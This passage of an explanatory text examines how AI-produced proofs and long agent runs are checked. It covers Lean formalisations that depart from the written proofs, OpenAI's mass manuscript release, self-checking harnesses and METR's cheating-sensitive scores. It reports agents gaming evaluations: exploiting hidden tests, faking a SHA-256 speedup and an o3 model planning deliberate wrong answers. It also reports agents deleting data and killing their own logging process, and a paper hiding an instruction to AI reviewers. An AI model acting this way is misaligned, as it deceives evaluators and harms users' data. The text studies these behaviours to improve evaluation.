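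Their simplest example uses the cubic from the beginning of this section. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The wrong proof claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative. Both claims are false, since at x = 0 the cubic is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The model instead found the right factorisation and returned a correct proof. A user who checked only that Lean accepted the result would have concluded that the original argument was correct.

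A system can also replace an argument that was already correct. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues supplied a valid proof of a fact about symmetric matrices that used a change of coordinates. The Lean version skipped that step and took a more direct route. This can happen because the system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the attempt proves the theorem. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

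They then found the same thing in OpenAI's release. Lemma 8.6 of the paper is about functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a function F, the problem is to find another function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. The lemma states how smooth F has to be. Controlling the first m derivatives of the solution requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

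The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies k, and each extra derivative of F that is controlled makes the high-frequency waves smaller by about one factor of |k|. Solving for the answer loses one of these factors, and taking m derivatives of it loses m more. Starting with m + 4 therefore leaves waves that shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum is finite for any power faster than 1/|k|², so the paper's count appears to work. The Lean proof uses a slightly looser estimate that leaves 1/|k|⁴ and needs one more derivative, so it proves a weaker bound and doesn't establish the paper's.

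The other mismatch is in the part of the paper that rules out alternative solutions. To conclude that *no* smooth solution lasts forever, it isn't enough to exhibit one motion that breaks down, because a different, well-behaved motion might fit the same starting point and force. The paper takes two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities, w, must be zero. On the way, it bounds a "pressure flux", a quantity that combines w with the difference in pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. Leaving out the subscripts, the paper's bound is

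(C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

and the one in Lean is

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

B measures the size of w inside the ball and A measures how steeply w varies. A appears only in the Lean bound, and there is no simple way to convert that bound into the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues traced the difference to the methods of proof. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity, while the Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators, which introduces an extra derivative. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

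For both mismatches, the article shows GPT-6 Astra pointing out the difference in about three minutes. The model's agreement is weak evidence, because the prompts included the authors' suspicion of a mistranslation. But the article also sets the relevant lines of Lean beside the paper's equations, so readers can compare the two themselves.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they say they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They have shown that, at least in these places, the release contains something close to two proofs, and that Lean has checked only one of them. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the internal model's agents found the argument and GPT-6 Astra wrote the formal version. The Lean check is still some evidence for the written proof, because a formal proof guided by a badly broken argument would probably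 have taken longer than 17 hours. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work, with m + 4 derivatives, has to check it in the ordinary way.

### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove, in their informal wording, that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". The proof extends the textbook example in which the number n didn't exist. For each polynomial with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other variables, a passage defines n as the smallest whole number for which the polynomial can't equal zero, whatever whole numbers the other variables take. A faithful translator would have to know whether such an n exists, and refuse to translate the passage if it doesn't.

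A known theorem lets us turn the question of whether a given program stops on input n into the question of whether such a polynomial can equal zero. Asking whether the smallest n exists is then like asking whether a program runs forever on some input. Alan Turing showed that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Even a machine that could always tell would not be enough here. It could check one input after another, but if the program stopped on all of them, the machine would never finish. Bastounis and colleagues then build more complicated definitions that make the problem harder without limit.

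The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text and always gives the right verdict. It matters much less for any particular paper. Human translators face the same limit, and an AI translator can get around it by sometimes answering "I don't know". It could also require a proof that n exists before going on, which a mathematical author should provide anyway. The theorem also doesn't explain the two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, where all the objects were well defined. A more ordinary cause is that the process rewarded any proof Lean would accept.

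Translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing it with the paper doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to check that translation too. In *Unit* (2026), Thierry Coquand, who helped create the kind of type theory that Lean uses, suggests a partial remedy. He has written a simpler proof checker that reports which definitions it looked up at each step. A reader can compare these with the definitions that the written proof mentions at the same point and look more closely at any unexplained difference. Coquand notes that even perfect agreement can't rule out a different argument or a mistranslated statement.

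### Correct, but not understood

Many mathematicians' main complaint about the result is that the proof is hard to understand, not that it might be wrong. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working towards the same problem with a colleague at Anthropic, called it terribly written, though he wasn't satisfied with the writing in his own rushed paper either. In a joint statement that September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal described solving problems as a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

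Their complaint makes sense given why people cared about the problem. Engineers will go on using the equations as before, but Buckmaster hoped a solution would provide new tools for understanding complicated fluid motion, which might eventually improve models of turbulence. Knowing only that smooth motion can break down, however certain the result, provides very little of that. The value lies in knowing why the terms cancel and whether the same trick would work elsewhere, perhaps without the outside force.

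Neither the Lean code nor the agents' reasoning is a good substitute for a clear explanation. The code contains every step but doesn't distinguish the important ones from the routine ones. The reasoning traces might show which approaches the agents tried first and what led them to the vortex, which a finished proof doesn't include. But at about three quarters of a word per token, the 130 billion tokens come to nearly 100 billion words, which would take more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. Gómez-Serrano asked for "some serious re-writing" of the paper, after which he thought the proof could help to advance the field.

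## How are results checked when no program can check them?

Most research results come without a formal proof, so someone who knows the field has to read the argument or, if the result is experimental, repeat the work. In 2026 OpenAI tested the limits of this kind of checking, first with ten proofs at once and later with hundreds.

### Ten proofs in a week

Eleven mathematicians set up the First Proof challenge in February 2026 to see whether AI systems could solve research problems that couldn't have been in their training data. The organisers chose ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and kept their own solutions encrypted while the challenge ran. They also tested some public models themselves. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for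 all ten problems, but expert reviewers found only two of the proofs correct.

OpenAI posted ten attempts on 14 February, produced with a model it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six had a high chance of being correct, based on expert feedback. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on 20 February, lowered the count to five. The company had changed its mind about problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several more attempts were still under review.

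The first opinion on the proof for problem 2 was favourable, but the proof was probably wrong. This also happens in ordinary refereeing, because a reader who follows an argument and finds no mistake may have missed one. Someone who can compare the argument with the official solution is much better placed to find it. Scientific American reported that experts began to question some of the submitted solutions almost as soon as the organisers released the answers, and that proper vetting would take days.

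For some attempts, OpenAI's staff also got feedback from experts and then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of the proof. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts by hand and submitted that. Both practices make it harder to say what the experts' verdict applies to, though they don't make a proof less valid. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation, and the organisers planned a second round with tighter controls.

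### One proof, checked before release

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a single result, and this time outside mathematicians checked the proof before the release. The proof refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about the *unit-distance problem*, which is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. For example, nine points in a three-by-three grid with spacing 1 have twelve such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum for n points grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for any ε above 0, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

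OpenAI's result, which people call a counterexample, can't be checked with a calculator, unlike the four fifth powers that refuted Euler. The conjecture it refutes concerns what happens as n grows, so no single arrangement of points can contradict it. A refutation has to describe arrangements for infinitely many values of n and prove that each has more than n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0. This requires a general argument, which someone has to read to check.

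OpenAI's argument used algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry know well. One of the outside mathematicians, Jacob Tsimerman, wrote in their companion paper about the argument that he had once tried and failed to construct a counterexample himself, according to a reader's comment on the Substack newsletter vzocca. He had considered using number systems of ever higher degree, which the commenter says OpenAI's proof does, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work. A reviewer with that experience knows where such an argument is likely to fail.

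The review also raised a citation problem. A passage of the mathematicians' commentary, which a reader quoted under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, says the AI-written paper didn't properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. After the release, other people's work tested the proof further. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days, and adapting an argument usually requires understanding it in detail.

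OpenAI could still check everything it released that August, when it announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

### The release of 6 October

Two months later, OpenAI published results faster than it could check them. On 6 October it put 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, in a public repository. The manuscripts came from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI had given roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to release the results but did not endorse them.

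The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, which used thousands of agents.

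About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Information Age (2026) puts the number with a proof at 300, which fits that percentage if each manuscript has one main result. If so, about 420 manuscripts had only their written argument to support them. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae (2026), the revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation.

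Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. A second article by Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts without saying whether they worked for OpenAI. If an internal audit found the error within a day of the release, OpenAI could presumably have run the audit before the release.

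The three withdrawals and 14 revisions make 17 manuscripts, about 2.4% of the release. This count dates from the first days, when hardly anyone had had time to read a whole manuscript closely, so it is best taken as a minimum. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

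### Why a count of papers misleads

The three withdrawn papers contained one mistake between them. If one manuscript proves a lemma that two others use, an error in the lemma affects all three. Successes can be linked too, because one good idea can produce several correct papers. The total of 722 manuscripts therefore overstates how many independent successes the model had. The count of 372 families is probably closer, though families can also share ideas.

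Shared arguments also make a sample less informative. Suppose a reader checks 30 manuscripts at random and finds no errors. If errors occur independently, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all the manuscripts are wrong. But if the 30 come from only ten families, and the manuscripts in each family are either all right or all wrong, she has made only ten independent checks, and the limit rises to about 26%.

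If reviewers know which papers depend on which, they can better choose what to read first. A mistake in a manuscript that ten others use could invalidate all eleven, so it makes sense to start with that one. In ordinary papers, unlike in Lean, authors have to state these dependencies themselves. OpenAI made some of them clearer in its revisions.

### Too few readers

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. According to Infobae, citing a New Scientist interview, only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, a much smaller share than in the whole release. He expected the community to take time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts overwhelming; OpenAI had collected them in a guide of about 40 pages.

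Many of these manuscripts take longer to check than they took to produce, unlike a certificate. The model needed a few hours per result, while referees can take years over a long technical paper. If a specialist could check each of the 420 manuscripts that have no Lean proof in a week, which is optimistic for many of them, checking them all would take one person about eight years. Nobody knows enough areas of mathematics to do it alone. One of the withdrawn papers, for example, was about the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, which most mathematicians couldn't referee.

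Poor writing makes results harder to check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an article republished by Information Age that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Editors have long used bad writing as a quick sign of bad mathematics. The Navier–Stokes paper was badly written but its theorem was correct, so this sign has become less reliable just when editors need it more.

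Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Specialists could then have spent their time on what the theorems mean and whether the formal statements match them. The other manuscripts could have followed as OpenAI formalised their proofs or reviewers became available. The argument for publishing everything at once is that outside readers can find errors too, and that a mathematician working on one of the problems would rather see an unchecked proof now than a checked one next year. These are good reasons to make drafts available, but weaker reasons to announce them as results.

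OpenAI was more cautious with its next major claim. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They published it about a month later, after complaints about the secrecy. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post highly critical of OpenAI, the committee's assessments of the central claim mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims as stated in words, and its assessments of two further parts are "highly incomplete".

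OpenAI described one of those parts as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. After only a quick look, the post's author dismissed that description, objecting that the construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. This is one critic's view, but the objection would stand even if every step of the proof were right, and it takes a physicist to raise it.

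### Why an experiment can't be checked from its report

In an experimental paper, the authors decide what the reader sees. They can even include text that some readers will see and others will miss. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

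More often, the problem is something the paper leaves out. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model two points more accurate. It may have discarded the training runs in which the method did worse, which is the same problem as with the forty attempts. It may also have chosen its analysis after seeing the scores. If it could use either of two accuracy measures, keep or drop unusual runs, and stop training at any of three points, it had twelve analyses to choose from. If the method were useless and each analysis had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one would look successful would be about 46%. The analyses share data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

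The numbers can also be invented. Simple checks can sometimes catch careless inventions. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.48 is impossible. A 2026 psychology paper about using AI at work described a survey of 1,923 adults. Sandra Grinschgl of the University of Bern noticed that the bars in a chart didn't match the values on their labels. The journal retracted the paper after its only author refused to share the data, Retraction Watch reports. The mismatch showed that something was wrong but not whether the survey was real, and the same check would miss a forger who drew the bars correctly.

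An outsider can check more if she gets the code, scores or action log as well as the text. With the code for the training experiment, she can check whether the analysis produces the reported two points, and she may find a mistake that the text doesn't mention, such as test questions that got into the training data. With the scores from every training run, she can try the other eleven analyses. But a file of scores doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, and an agent that leaves failed runs out of its report can leave them out of the file too. The action log would help because it records the runs the agent started.

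The strongest check is to repeat the experiment. A reader who retrains the model from the same random starting values should get almost the same scores, which confirms that the reported result occurred. Retraining from new starting values shows whether the improvement was luck. One failed repetition doesn't prove the result wrong, though. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, and a small difference in the setup may also explain the failure. Repeating the work can also take as much computing as the original, which is a serious obstacle when an agent has run for two days and used a large amount.

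Even a repeatable experiment may fail to answer its question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two research questions from unpublished papers. Agents carried out all the engineering, and the researchers who had worked on the original questions judged the agents' papers and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with a different model gave similar results.

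This is a good way to choose reviewers, because the agents couldn't look up the original papers and the judges had already worked through the same problems, so they knew the likely pitfalls. But the judges may have been too attached to their own approach to assess another one fairly. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. If the judges would accept half of all such papers, they would still reject both a quarter of the time, and even if they would accept 78%, they would reject both about 5% of the time. The study does show that an agent can get all the code working and write a complete paper without convincing the people best placed to judge it.

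### Can AI systems do the checking?

Because so few specialists are available, an obvious alternative is to have an AI system read the papers. Lee tried this with the October release by asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the results. Its response described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This verdict is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives the same one for correct proofs.

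*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a more systematic method on office and programming tasks, such as writing reports, building spreadsheets and fixing code. The same model does each task and checks it, without reference answers or the grading criteria. It first makes ten separate attempts. When checking, it can see all ten outputs, the records of how it produced them, and the source files.

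In the worked example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025, and for simplicity there are only three attempts. Two give 100 million dollars, from a draft of the financial report, and the third gives 120 million dollars, from the final version. One copy of the model investigates the disagreement and finds in the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. Another copy tries to refute what all three attempts agree on, and finds in the source that the currency is euros. A third copy, which hasn't seen the other two at work, weighs their findings, picks the best output and corrects it to 120 million euros. A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars.

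Agreement between attempts was also a poor guide to correctness on actual tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts per task on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, graders marked it wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right answer 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

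The averages over five benchmarks were as follows, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Checker with the same files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
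| Perfect choice among the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness's full method improved the score on every benchmark, adding 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude before rounding, which is a worthwhile gain for a model checking itself. But when it only chooses among the ten attempts, it gets less than a third of the gain that always picking the best one would bring. Its final outputs still lose more than 40 points on average, so a report that passes this check is far from guaranteed to be right.

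Most of the benefit of VeriHarness comes from tasks on which the attempts disagree. On the 262 such tasks in APEX-Agents, its choices beat the average attempt by 6.1 points. On the 154 tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, the gain was only 0.6 points, because any improvement had to come from finding an error that the model had made every time. The part of the checker that challenges agreement never rejected a claim that all the attempts had right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of these misses, it had confirmed a correct earlier step, but the mistake was in a later one.

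A checker is much less useful when it tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a checker misses 10% of errors in general. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, only 1% of the claims are wrong and undetected. If the checker goes wrong for the same reasons as the model, the figure could be close to 10%. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models mostly confirm their own work when they check it, and that models from the same family tend to make the same errors. Using a checker from another developer should help, though two models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

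The blind spots can be reduced by having the checker read its past failures together with the graders' marks and write itself new instructions. One instruction was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts. When the checker started with no instructions, this raised the score on new APEX-Agents tasks by 11 points. But the method needs tasks that someone has already graded, so specialists would first have to find enough of the errors in the October manuscripts themselves for a checker to learn from.

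## What does a final score hide about a long run?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way to grade each one. For long tasks, the grader is usually a program that inspects what the agent has produced when it stops. It might run tests on software the agent repaired, or compare a number with an answer key. Nobody has to read the runs, so one person can grade thousands.

But agents can reach the same end state in very different ways. Suppose the weather service turned its job into a benchmark task, with a program that times the agent's version and compares its maps with the old ones for twenty archived days. All five of these runs would pass.

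| How the run passed | What the action log shows | What only the reasoning trace could show |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: the agent found the slow file reading and fixed it | It timed each part of the program, then changed the slowest | Why it expected the fix to work |
| Luck: it changed settings until something helped | Forty unrelated changes, one of which worked | Whether it had any reason to try that one |
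| A shortcut: it copied a fast version from a forgotten folder | It opened the folder and copied the file | Whether it realised that the engineer wanted new work |
| Reward hacking: it stored the finished maps for the twenty test days | How it found out which days were in the test | Whether it knew the program would fail on other days |
| Harm: it deleted a colleague's data to free disk space | The deletion | Whether it noticed whose data it was |

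*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. An evaluator can use the log, but not the score, to distinguish all five runs. The trace, to the extent that it is accurate, would also show the agent's reasons, which matter mostly for predicting what the agent will do next time.

### When cheating decides the score

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

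METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. Task length means the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not the time the model spends working. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

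METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out.

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
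| Not at all (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how the same set of runs can give such different answers. Suppose the model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, so its horizon is below 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the eight attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%, which puts the horizon at 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The horizon is then above 16 hours, possibly far above, and measuring it would require longer tasks.

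None of these methods is neutral. Counting cheating as failure probably underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with skills it never used. If a model cheats most on the tasks it finds hard, discarding those runs leaves the easier ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding them also meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

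METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

To tell cheating from success, METR needed much more than the final submissions. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are actions, so a reader with the task's instructions and an action log that includes the contents of every submission should be able to spot them. METR ran the tasks in its own harness, which can record such a log, and OpenAI also gave it access to the model's raw reasoning. METR doesn't say in its post which record it used to identify each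 case. The reasoning is probably the main evidence for the post's separate observation that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

Any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success, even in the 11.3-hour estimate. METR also believes that the prompts and wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate.

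Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in research tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores*, they gave seven models 36 long tasks, such as speeding up a program or developing a better AI model. Each task starts from a working but deliberately poor version, which the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve. A program then scores the final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

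Li and colleagues took the best of the three attempts for each model and task, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the resulting 252 solutions. Sixteen exploited some quirk of the evaluation. Eight of these came from GPT-5.5, more than a fifth of its 36 solutions. Only three of the 252 were new approaches. The researchers checked the supposedly new approaches by hand but not the other categories, so the count of sixteen rests on a model's judgement.

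In a follow-up experiment, the models wrote down lessons from one task and used them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted a trick it called "semantic mocking". Its next task was to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of some data. Its program computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. The model's best score rose by 0.62, but the function was no faster.

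### When the score is too low

Reading the runs can also show that an agent deserved a better score. In the weather example, an agent might write a good program and fail because the test machine lacks software the program needs.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects real cases of this kind. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, raised a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. On another benchmark, a scoring bug had led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

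Kirgis and colleagues use "log" to mean a record of the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Most of their examples don't depend on the reasoning, but one clearly does. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly on purpose. A grader who sees only the answers can't distinguish deliberate mistakes from not knowing the physics.

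Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues studied runs by 13 models, counting a task as passed only if the agent would succeed in five attempts out of five. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. For example, it might require a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

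Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had averaged about 1.6% on the flawed ones. Some rise was to be expected, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Still, a reader can verify the flaws from the conversation, the booking database, the policy and the answer key, without seeing the agents' hidden reasoning.

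### Equal scores for different work

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the same benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. An airline that chose between them on the score alone could end up paying a lot of improper refunds.

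Li and colleagues looked for such differences more systematically. They told the agents to save a version after every round of work, and used the scores of these versions to calculate three numbers for each run. *Solution framing* measures how soon the run reaches a good solution and how good that solution is. *Execution* measures how reliably the agent's changes run and give correct results. *Feedback control* measures how well the agent keeps its gains and recovers from changes that make things worse.

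| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| First scored version, as a share of the run's best score | 45% | 84% |
| Scored versions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same final score, but Gemini usually started near its best score and made few further versions, while GPT-5.5 started lower and kept improving. If this pattern holds elsewhere, more time would help GPT-5.5 more than Gemini.

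Measures of process can mislead too. Gemini's better result for feedback control comes largely from its few setbacks, which is unsurprising given how few versions it saved. When it did have a setback, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues report this and recommend reading the three numbers together with the more detailed figures.

All these measurements come from saved versions, commands and scores, so they don't cover ideas that an agent considered but never tried. If GPT-5.5 thought of Gemini's opening move and rejected it, only the reasoning trace could show that.

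### Harm on the way to a pass

A run can earn full marks and still do damage that the test doesn't measure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the job, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

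Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line computer use and biological data analysis. To look for harm, they ran a keyword search and had an AI judge assess each candidate action in the context of the whole run. The main judge flagged 65 actions as unsafe. Most of them overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. The judge rated all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible.

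Very few of these were in successful runs. Between 3 and 14 runs that the benchmarks scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive step, depending on which of two AI judges is right. The paper's counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%. A company with a thousand successful runs a week could expect roughly three to twelve such incidents a week. The rate may well be different for current models, since most of the runs used models from 2025. The paper is also an unfinished draft in which some totals disagree, so these figures are approximate.

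The destructive commands appear in the action log, as long as the log is intact. One agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. It is harder to establish whether an agent knew it was taking a risk. Rahman and colleagues report that in 97% of the unsafe actions the agent didn't acknowledge any risk, but they could judge this only from the text recorded during the run. A model like GPT-5, whose raw reasoning OpenAI withholds, might have weighed the risk in reasoning that the researchers never saw.

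### Would better tests be enough?

Benchmark designers can prevent many of these problems without reading any logs. They can keep the tests on a machine the agent can't reach, cut off its internet access, and remove old files that contain the solution. In the SHA-256 task, supplying new data after the clock starts would have made the stored fingerprint useless. The weather service could choose its test days after the agent has finished. A test can also look for damage, for instance by checking that a colleague's data is still there.

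Scoring the final result works even if the developer publishes nothing about the run, and it treats every model the same way. Evaluators can also combine it with a closer look at the output. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers, who can see the problems by reading the code, would reject about half the solutions that pass a popular programming benchmark.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark would remove much of the need for logs, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut in a long task. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack on the hidden tests supports their doubt, since hiding the tests was supposed to prevent cheating. Designers also have to find out which tests need fixing. Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline had problems, which were found by examining runs that failed when they should have passed. Once a test is repaired, though, later evaluators may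 be able to use it without reading the logs.

Another objection is that finding an unexpected way to succeed is also a skill, and perhaps evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent works. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that copied its fast program can't do the same for the next program if nobody has written a fast version.

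The most practical objection is that people can't read all these logs, and AI judges make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task and costs less than making more runs. Their results partly support this. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 flawed airline tasks, but also 12 of the 25 sound ones, so a person still had to check each one. Human reviewers don't fully agree either. Another team reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand and reached the same verdict on 41.

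AI judges do much worse with an open-ended question. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs where human annotators had already marked it. The best model found the exact step in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the command-line runs, compared with 63% of the much shorter biology runs. A small model they trained for this task did better. For now, an evaluator who asks a general-purpose model where a two-day run went wrong will probably get a wrong answer.

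### Too few runs and too few long tasks

Even if evaluators interpreted every run perfectly, they would still have too few long tasks to work from. The test suite behind GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon has 228 tasks, but only five of them take a skilled person 16 hours or more. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours therefore depends mostly on extending a curve beyond the data. Repeating the five tasks a hundred times each would give a precise success rate for those five, but little information about other long tasks.

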